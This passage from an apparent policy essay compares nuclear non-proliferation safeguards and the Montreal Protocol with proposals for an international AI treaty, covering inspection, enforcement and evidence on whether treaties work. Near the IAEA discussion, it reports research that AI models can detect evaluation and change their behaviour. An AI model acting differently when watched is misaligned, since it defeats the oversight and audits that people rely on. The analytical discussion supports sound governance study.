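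The IAEA also monitors nuclear material between counts. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras so that they can rely on earlier measurements instead of repeating them. On visits, they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure items, and take samples for laboratories. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists ways to hide missing material, including dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and material borrowed from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

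The same glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The detection goals in the table come from the IAEA's 2001 edition and apply where the agency has not ruled out secret nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
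|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals quantify the detection delay that was so important in the repeated game. The goal for bomb-ready metal looks too slow, because a state that had prepared everything else could make the metal into bomb parts about three weeks before the agency expects to notice.

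The 2001 edition also shows how the agency balances missed cheating against false accusations. The agency designs its sampling plans to have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance and a 20% chance where it accepts low assurance. It usually limits the chance of a false alarm in a statistical test to 5%, so an honest state that went through 20 such tests a year could expect about one false alarm. This is why the agency responds to a discrepancy by investigating it. If states had followed the unforgiving strategy of the repeated game, false alarms would have caused the regime to collapse long ago.

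All of this concerns material that a state has declared, and Iraq showed that checking declared material can miss a weapons programme. Iraq was a treaty member, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The scale of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access.

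The agency responded with new methods and new legal powers. Inspectors now wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories test the cloths for microscopic uranium particles and measure their enrichment, which can reveal work that a state left out of its records. The 1997 Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including ones where the state has declared no nuclear material, but it is a separate agreement that states can decline. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of those also had the protocol in force. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137.

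When inspectors can't resolve a problem, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 governments. The board can find a state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Each of the council's five permanent members, the same five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, can veto either measure.

### The record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In late 2026 there are nine. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it. But Kennedy was giving a warning and had no model of what would happen without a treaty, so the gap between twenty and nine can't simply be credited to the NPT.

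South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the treaty in 1991. President de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and inspectors who went through the production records found no sign that material was missing. The treaty probably didn't persuade South Africa to disarm, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading and apartheid was ending. But the treaty and its inspectors gave the government a way to prove what it had done.

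The non-proliferation regime failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb, even though inspectors detected a problem early. The country joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, and their analysis soon showed that its account of its plutonium production couldn't be right. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, suspended it, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactors in a deal with the United States. When that deal collapsed, it expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors first found the discrepancy.

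Iran stayed in the treaty. In 2015, after years of sanctions, it agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment and accept extra monitoring. The United States left this deal, known as the JCPOA, in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that Iran then exceeded the limits and, from February 2021, blocked the deal's extra monitoring. The Washington Institute, a think tank, notes that observers documented clear Iranian compliance only while the United States was in the deal, and that both the Obama and the first Trump administrations certified that compliance.

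On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Alhurra's *The IAEA Doesn't Trust Tehran. Should the Rest of the World?* reports that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. That is at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

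No inspector has checked that stockpile since. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the plants the attacks had not hit, but Iran cancelled the agreement on access later that month. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency doesn't know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, because the war began on the day inspectors were due to visit it.

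In November 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle remained (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors are supposed to verify this kind of nuclear material every month, but by then they had not done so for 17 months.

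The quarrel also kept the treaty's 2026 review conference from agreeing on a document. Members hold these conferences about every five years, and this one, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without agreement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

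That may be too gloomy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. The treaty's obligations don't depend on a closing statement, and delegates continued to express general support for the treaty. Still, three failed conferences suggest that members can keep a regime going long after they have lost the ability to improve it.

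### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Like other compliance records, the NPT's is hard to interpret, because governments that did not want a bomb could sign while giving up little. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used governments' behaviour towards other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to join treaties, and adjusted for that when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which is some of the best evidence that the treaty mattered. But a general inclination to join treaties is an imperfect guide to whether a government secretly wants a bomb, and so few states have seriously sought one that a handful of unusual cases could change the result.

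Other researchers give more credit to alliances. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to seek their own weapons. Protection also gives the protector leverage. Gene Gerzhoy argued in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that Washington stopped West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons partly by threatening to withdraw its protection. American pressure also helped stop South Korea and Taiwan.

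The threat of sanctions may have kept some countries from seeking nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller noted that the sanctions the United States actually imposed had mostly failed. He argued that the threat deterred governments that depended on the United States from ever starting a programme, so the sanctions mostly fell on the governments that minded them least.

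The treaty's effect is hard to separate from this pressure. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 under pressure from Washington, so a statistical comparison may attribute to the treaty what was really Washington's doing. But ratification also brought inspectors to South Korea and gave Washington a clear standard by which to judge South Korea's behaviour. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), treat the regime as collusion between superpowers that both wanted few nuclear states. Their account fits well with an episode from 1977, when the Soviet Union spotted a nuclear test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert and told the United States. Pressure from the two powers led South Africa to abandon the test.

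The treaty probably had some effect of its own. But it always had at least one superpower behind it, and usually two, so we have little evidence of what it would have achieved alone.

### What advocates take from it

Advocates of AI treaties point out that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China therefore doesn't rule out a treaty on AI.

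The NPT shows that rivals can cooperate, but the United States and the Soviet Union were cooperating to restrict other countries. They kept competing with each other, and the Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. The NPT is therefore a fairly close precedent for an agreement in which the United States and China stop dangerous AI from spreading to third countries, but a much weaker one for a cap on training that would restrain both of them.

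Advocates can also point to the order of events. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, 11 years before the treaty. In its early years it promoted nuclear power and inspected only particular plants and supplies. The treaty later extended inspections to whole national programmes, and the Additional Protocol extended them again. Governments could likewise set up an AI agency with modest duties before agreeing on any cap, and Belfield similarly proposes building up from domestic regulation. The timetable is discouraging, though, because the treaty came 15 years after Eisenhower's speech and the Additional Protocol 44 years after it.

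### Would the bargain carry over to AI?

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House rejected this precedent in a 2023 article, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. A common reason for doubt is that governments don't agree on what the danger from AI is. Several of the works that Hatz reviews contrast this disagreement with the world's response to Hiroshima.

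But the shared horror of Hiroshima didn't produce a treaty for 23 years, during which four more countries tested a bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping further spread. On this view, governments need a common interest in one particular limit, but can disagree about much else. The policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks such an interest already exists for some basic standards. He observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build. Boudreaux and colleagues are more cautious, and doubt that the major powers will reach a multilateral agreement until they share an idea of what stable competition in AI would look like.

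The objection that AI is a commercial technology is harder to answer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025 that non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one use. Private companies also develop most frontier AI, a problem Ian Stewart raised in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023).

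Optimists can reply that nuclear technology is commercial too. Private companies run many reactors, and governments are responsible for them under the treaty. The regime also concentrated on the few materials that can fuel a bomb, rather than trying to control all of nuclear science, and an AI regime could likewise concentrate on the largest training runs. Brundage thinks the supply chain for computing would be easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because there is only one TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, and one ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce them.

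That reply works for the role of companies but leaves a difference in cost. The Bushehr reactor runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while a weapon needs about 90%, so Iran could give up weapons-grade uranium and still generate electricity. A training run has no such gap between its civilian and its military use, since one model may write software, find new drugs and plan cyberattacks. A country that accepted a cap on training would be giving up commercial growth as well as a weapon. The NPT rarely asked that of anyone. (Critics also object that nobody can count software like uranium, a question about verification more than about politics.)

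Many governments have also resented the treaty's division of the world into nuclear powers and everyone else. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called it "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Nearly every country joined anyway, so an unequal bargain can evidently last. An AI agreement's chances would depend heavily on which countries it put at a disadvantage. If the United States and China were both among the privileged, the resentment would come from places such as India and Europe, and the agreement might survive it. If China had to accept second place, the agreement probably wouldn't survive. China denounced the NPT as a superpower scheme and stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power from the beginning. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's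 lead.

The treaty compensated states without nuclear weapons by promising them civilian nuclear technology, which can also help them build weapons. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. An AI treaty that compensated its poorer members with access to advanced models would run a similar risk, because they might be able to use those models to build better ones.

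Hatz defends the nuclear comparison more generally. Hatz argues that, even if AI and nuclear weapons are very different, the comparison gives people precise language for discussing rivalry, helps them see which proposals are likely to fail, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't help the optimist's argument much, because a precedent can provide useful warnings without making success more likely.

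### Enforcement and the bombing of Iran

Akash Wasil, who has studied what the IAEA's history implies for AI, uses Iran and Syria as case studies of the agency's trouble with enforcement. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Syria cleared the site and let inspectors see it once, in June 2008, when they found particles of uranium. The agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor. The following month its board referred Syria to the Security Council over the objections of Russia and China, but the council took no action.

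The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, which probably helped to bring about the 2015 deal. The sanctions resolutions came back into effect in 2025, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025), though Russia and China dispute that. Either way, inspectors have not been let back in as a result. The two main parties to any AI treaty would presumably be permanent members of the council, so it would be useless against either of them.

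Belfield's proposed chip agreement would instead bar a state without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced chips, without first requiring a UN vote. This could work well against most countries. It would have little effect on the United States, which designs the leading chips, and less effect on China as Chinese factories improved.

Iran was bombed in June 2025, so its case doesn't fit the usual criticism of weak enforcement, which is that nothing happens to violators. Brundage, who supports an IAEA for AI, drew a different lesson in a piece written during the bombing. He thinks the real IAEA largely has the access and credibility that such a body would need. Hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran. Those conclusions didn't prevent a war, because an inspectorate can establish facts but can't tell governments what to do about a state that won't follow the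 rules.

The attacks also made the facts harder to establish. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calls them a major blow to the verification regime as well as to Iran's programme. They may also have made inspection less attractive to other governments, since Iran was attacked while it was still in the treaty and admitting inspectors, though with restrictions, whereas North Korea left and has nuclear weapons. Iran has since told the agency that it fears for the confidentiality of what inspectors learn, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. A government considering opening its data centres to foreign inspectors might worry that it was helping a rival choose targets.

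Iran's record under the JCPOA partly supports the optimists. Iran kept to the deal while the other side did too, and Brundage thinks it plausible that the deal could have averted the crisis if it had survived. The deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give diplomats time to react to any violation. Brundage warns that the equivalent margin for AI might be months, but might also be hours or even seconds.

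He also expects AI inspectors to face what he calls a "last mile" problem. Nuclear inspectors could measure enrichment in Iran fairly well, but they couldn't determine whether the country's leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. An AI agency might likewise track the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

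Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help watch for such changes, though he says nobody knows how well this would work. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, a difficulty that nuclear inspectors never had. Full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this problem.

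## The Montreal Protocol on ozone as a precedent

The superpowers used the NPT mainly to restrain other countries, whereas the countries that pushed hardest for the ozone treaties also restricted themselves. In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half the world's use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that did most of the damage to the ozone layer. By 1996 its factories had almost stopped making them. This is the best example optimists have of a leading power agreeing by treaty to give up a profitable technology and then doing so.

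### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

Manufacturers began using CFCs in refrigerators around 1930 because, unlike earlier coolants, they were neither flammable nor toxic. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine breaks down ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorine survives each reaction, so a single atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the sustainable development think tank IISD.

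*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how the United States and Europe responded differently to the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", but American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain, where Imperial Chemical Industries was one of the world's largest producers, earned foreign currency from CFC exports. In 1983 the United States proposed a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, which would have imposed on other countries a cost it had already paid.

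In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, and in 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit. Serious negotiations began that December. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

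The protocol required richer members to freeze their CFC use at its 1986 level and then halve it by 1998, which would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer members had until 2010. Members also extended the protocol to other chemicals, most recently in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry had adopted HFCs as substitutes because they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

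The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers, and the amount of these chemicals in the atmosphere has been falling since 1994. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Cause and effect are clearer for the Montreal Protocol than for the NPT because atmospheric chemists can calculate what would have happened if CFC use had kept growing, though not how far governments would have cut CFCs without a treaty.

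### How members tighten the limits

Three standing panels of experts advise the members: one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. Members must review the limits at least every four years, and the panels report before each review. As the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) explains, the experts set out options without recommending a policy, and they don't represent governments or companies.

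The technology panel includes people from the industries that use the chemicals. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) thinks this arrangement encouraged innovation. Once the panel identified a workable substitute, members could phase out the old chemical. Companies that saw this had a reason to develop the next substitute, since they could expect members to create a market for it.

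Most treaty amendments bind only the states that ratify them, so a reluctant government can opt out. Members of the Montreal Protocol need an amendment to add a new chemical, but they can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the richer members and a majority of the poorer ones. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member that stays in the treaty, including any that voted against it. In practice members have decided by consensus, though they all know that a vote is possible.

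Countries with low CFC use per person received a ten-year grace period. This made joining easier, but it also let them expand their CFC industries in the meantime. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the protocol, treats the grace period as a cause of instability.

In 1990 members added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. Seven countries from each group run the fund, and a decision needs a majority in both, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer countries had agreed to pay.

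### Why joining began to pay

A country that gives up CFCs bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, so it would rather leave the work to others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side deters cheating by threatening to cheat in return. That threat is weak when many countries share one ozone layer, because if the others resumed making CFCs to punish one cheater, they would expose their own citizens to more ultraviolet light. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that countries in this position can renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat, and that three or more countries may then be unable to sustain full cooperation.

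The Montreal negotiators chose a different punishment, restricting trade with non-members. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, obliges members to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and later to stop importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Members also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it was obeying the limits anyway.

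Barrett (2005), in *Environment and Statecraft*, argues that such trade restrictions changed countries' incentives to join. In an invented example of how this works, ten equal countries each decide whether to join a treaty. A country that joins loses 4 by giving up CFCs, but this benefits each of the ten countries, itself included, by 1. Under trade restrictions, a member also loses 1 for every country that stays out, and an outsider loses 1 for every member.

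| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade restrictions | Stay out, no trade restrictions | Join, with trade restrictions | Stay out, with trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

Without trade restrictions, a country always does better by 3 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although each would get 6 if they all joined. With the restrictions, a country does better by joining once seven others have joined, and equally well either way if six have. A treaty that everyone has joined is then stable even if every government is entirely selfish.

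But a world in which nobody joins is also stable, and the first countries to join do very badly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe linking trade to a shared good as, at best, a coordination game of this kind. The Montreal negotiators protected early joiners from having to make cuts while almost every other country was still outside the protocol. They agreed that it would take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

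The threat also had to be believable, since cutting off trade usually hurts both sides. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that leakage made the threat believable. If members stopped making CFCs and outsiders did not, production would move to the outsiders, and members would lose business without saving much ozone. Members therefore had a selfish reason to enforce the trade restrictions, though by Barrett's account they never needed to.

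It is hard to tell whether the threat of trade restrictions was necessary, because it was not carried out. When Russia warned in the mid-1990s that it would miss its deadline, other members hinted at restrictions, but donors also helped pay to close Russian factories. China and India, which had large home markets, joined only after being promised money. The trade threat probably worked best on smaller countries that depended on imports. In Barrett's account, payments also played a part by ensuring that poorer countries lost nothing by joining, while the restrictions meant they would lose by staying out.

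### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein explains American support more simply. He argues that the protocol was a bargain for the United States. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the American cost of complying at about $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It valued the benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion if other countries complied and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA and the President's Council of Economic Advisers both estimated that uncontrolled ozone loss would cause more than five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165.

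Estimates that run for almost two centuries depend heavily on the weight analysts give to future lives. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone tenfold, the true benefits would still have been more than six times the cost. Daniel Magraw, in a comment on a later version of Sunstein's article, questions cost-benefit analysis as a method and argues that governments may act for other reasons. But the Council's study did have some influence on this decision, because it helped to settle a dispute within the Reagan administration.

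The estimates weaken the precedent. If the United States stood to gain by acting alone, it was not in a prisoner's dilemma, and its compliance is weak evidence about whether a great power will keep a promise it is tempted to break. Sunstein also cites research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. That fits the objection of Downs and his co-authors that governments readily comply with treaties that require little. The complete phase-out of the 1990s required more, and poorer countries faced costs they would not have accepted without aid. Sunstein's explanation may therefore be right for the United States, and Barrett's for many of the countries that followed it.

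Some limits on AI could also be worth adopting even if other countries don't. For example, a government might stop its own companies from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. But a country that capped training alone might fall behind its rivals.

### What advocates carry over to AI

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed that governments first agree on broad aims and institutions and then add protocols on particular problems, much as the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention. A first AI agreement might oblige states only to share information and test models, and later ones could add limits as evidence accumulated. Expert panels could recommend changes to a compute threshold, as ozone experts inform new deadlines, and members could adopt them by adjustment, without waiting years for new ratifications.

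Governments used the same sequence for climate change, with much less success. They signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but emissions kept rising. Kyoto's limits lasted only five years, China and India had none, and the United States refused to ratify. A weak first agreement therefore becomes stronger only if its members have a reason to strengthen it. Members of the ozone agreement had cheaper substitutes and worsening news about the atmosphere.

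Advocates also want to penalize states that stay out. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that states refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from countries without certified regulation. The ozone negotiators planned a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvent. Members dropped it after experts judged it unworkable. Likewise, if one car factory used a forbidden AI system and another did not, their cars could be identical, and a customs officer could not tell them apart. Jehn argues in a 2026 essay on the protocol that climate policy faces a similar problem, because CFCs were a narrow class of goods, whereas almost everything people trade involves fossil fuel.

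Belfield's plan to restrict trade in advanced chips instead gives optimists a good reply. Chips are a narrow class of goods, and members of an AI agreement would also have a form of leakage to worry about, since research and investment could move to countries outside it. But a tipping point depends on outsiders needing the members' trade, so the threat of restrictions would still be weak against the United States and China.

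### Where AI differs

The number of companies is the least troubling difference. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began, and only a handful of companies train frontier AI, so concentration supports the optimist's argument in both cases. The companies' interests differ much more, though the difference is still one of degree. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and its chemists were well placed to sell the replacements, whereas an AI company's main business is the product that a cap would restrict.

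The best reply is that companies can also profit from a limit on their competitors. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible in the agreement so that CFC production would not move to countries outside it. The leading AI companies might similarly accept a cap if it held back the companies behind them, and Amodei has already called for pacing. But the trailing companies would probably resist it.

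The lack of substitutes is a more serious problem. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so consumers gave up very little. A cap on AI capabilities differs in kind from the ozone case, because no harmless product does the same job. Narrower limits differ from it only in degree, since a laboratory that needs to predict the shapes of proteins doesn't need a general-purpose agent that can also break into computers.

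Optimists can reply that the ozone negotiators also acted before perfect substitutes existed. Industry had made progress on substitutes by 1986, but the prospect of regulation gave it a reason to finish developing them and bring them to market. An AI agreement that tied its limits to safety milestones, as Pachocki proposes, might similarly create a market for safety methods. This would work only if researchers could find such methods, which is less certain than finding another coolant was.

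Methyl bromide shows what can happen when important users reject the substitutes. American farmers used this pesticide to sterilise soil, and Jehn describes how they lobbied for exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". In 2005, when the ban was supposed to take effect in richer countries, the protocol's members let the United States keep using more than a third of its 1991 amount, partly to grow strawberries. The exemptions later shrank to almost nothing, but it took years to overcome an interest group far weaker than the AI industry.

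The two cases differ most in military value. Armed forces used ozone-depleting chemicals, for example to clean electronics and put out fires in tanks and aircraft. They found replacements for many of these uses and kept recycled stocks for others. An army that gave up a fire-extinguishing gas had little reason to care whether its rival had done the same. With frontier AI, a rival's possession of the technology may itself be the threat. This difference in kind brings back the problem of relative gains, which the ozone negotiators mostly avoided.

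Optimists can answer by choosing limits that neither military would regret, such as a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves without permission. These limits could matter a great deal, but the ozone precedent provides almost no evidence about a cap on training.

Finally, scientists could measure the harm. They tracked ozone from the ground and from satellites, and as early as 1971 researchers had estimated that losing 1% of it would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. AI has no single measure like this, and many of the feared harms have not happened. Optimists can fairly say that this is partly a difference of degree, because governments signed the protocol in 1987, before the science was complete. A NASA panel confirmed only in 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. But the negotiators at least agreed on what to measure, and instruments could already detect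 the hole.

Air sampling also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which members had banned everywhere since 2010, were rising. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China. The Chinese authorities took action, and emissions fell. The rise had begun around 2012, so scientists took about six years to report it, even though all the illegal gas eventually reached the air they were sampling. The ozone layer could withstand that delay. A secret AI training run releases no distinctive gas, and six years is longer than the time between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

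## Whether the chosen precedents are typical

People who want an AI treaty tend to cite the agreements that worked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of states that coordinate their export controls) as proof that governments can control dangerous technologies. But if governments had made a hundred serious attempts of this kind, an advocate could name three successes whether ten had worked or ninety, so the list is almost no help in estimating how often such attempts succeed.

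One successful agreement between rivals shows that such agreements are possible, but optimists also need to show that a serious attempt would have a decent chance, so they have to count failures too. It isn't obvious which failures to include. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call arms control the exception, because most of the time states compete in military technology without agreeing on any limits. Many of those cases show only that governments rarely try. An estimate of how often trying works should be based on the agreements governments made and the serious proposals that failed.

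### Counting the effects of treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest count so far, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, in the journal PNAS. They looked for every quantitative study of a treaty among more than two countries. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 such studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. The combined analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

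Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, as studies associated it with an increase in child labour. They associated the GATT, a trade agreement, with a large decrease.

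Security is the category closest to a limit on AI, so this counts against a general faith in treaties. But finding no measurable effect doesn't show that there was none. The studies measured such different things that the researchers had to convert each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a study finds that a treaty cut a pollutant by 10%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, Z is 1 and the result is statistically insignificant. If a larger study finds the same cut with a standard error of 2 points, Z is 5, even though the treaty did equally well. A low average Z can therefore reflect small studies as well as weak treaties.

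The count also leaves out agreements between two countries, including START I and every other arms deal that only Washington and Moscow signed. Those deals are the nearest precedents for a bargain between the United States and China. An average over environmental treaties doesn't refute the evidence that atmospheric CFCs are falling.

Hoffman and colleagues also asked which design features helped. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by subject and by enforcement, so they did not choose these comparisons after seeing the results. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

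The result on oversight is a problem for the optimist, whose theory relies on inspectors. But inspection deters cheating in the repeated game only because the other side can retaliate, and many of the treaties in the sample lack that threat. If one government mistreats its prisoners, its neighbours won't retaliate by mistreating their own, so even a good report on the abuse may change nothing. Trade treaties do carry the threat, because a government that raises a tariff can expect one in return, and Poirier told Nautilus that they worked with or without enforcement clauses. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, oversight should help more in arms control than it does on average across the sample.

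Smaller negotiations also did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries, which favours a deal that starts with the United States and China. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing. Hoffman writes that they were much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from the date the treaty took legal force. He and Poirier suspect that negotiating changes governments' attitudes more than legal obligation does. But governments may just sign up to what they already meant to do, a possibility that Downs and his co-authors raised.

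Scholars have debated that possibility for an International Monetary Fund rule under which members can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that made the promise restricted payments less. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that those countries had already differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, conceded that such selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen out unwilling governments and constrain willing ones. They also calculated that selection explained little of the gap between the two sets of estimates. So selection makes treaties look more effective than they are, but scholars dispute by how much, even for a rule with decades of data.

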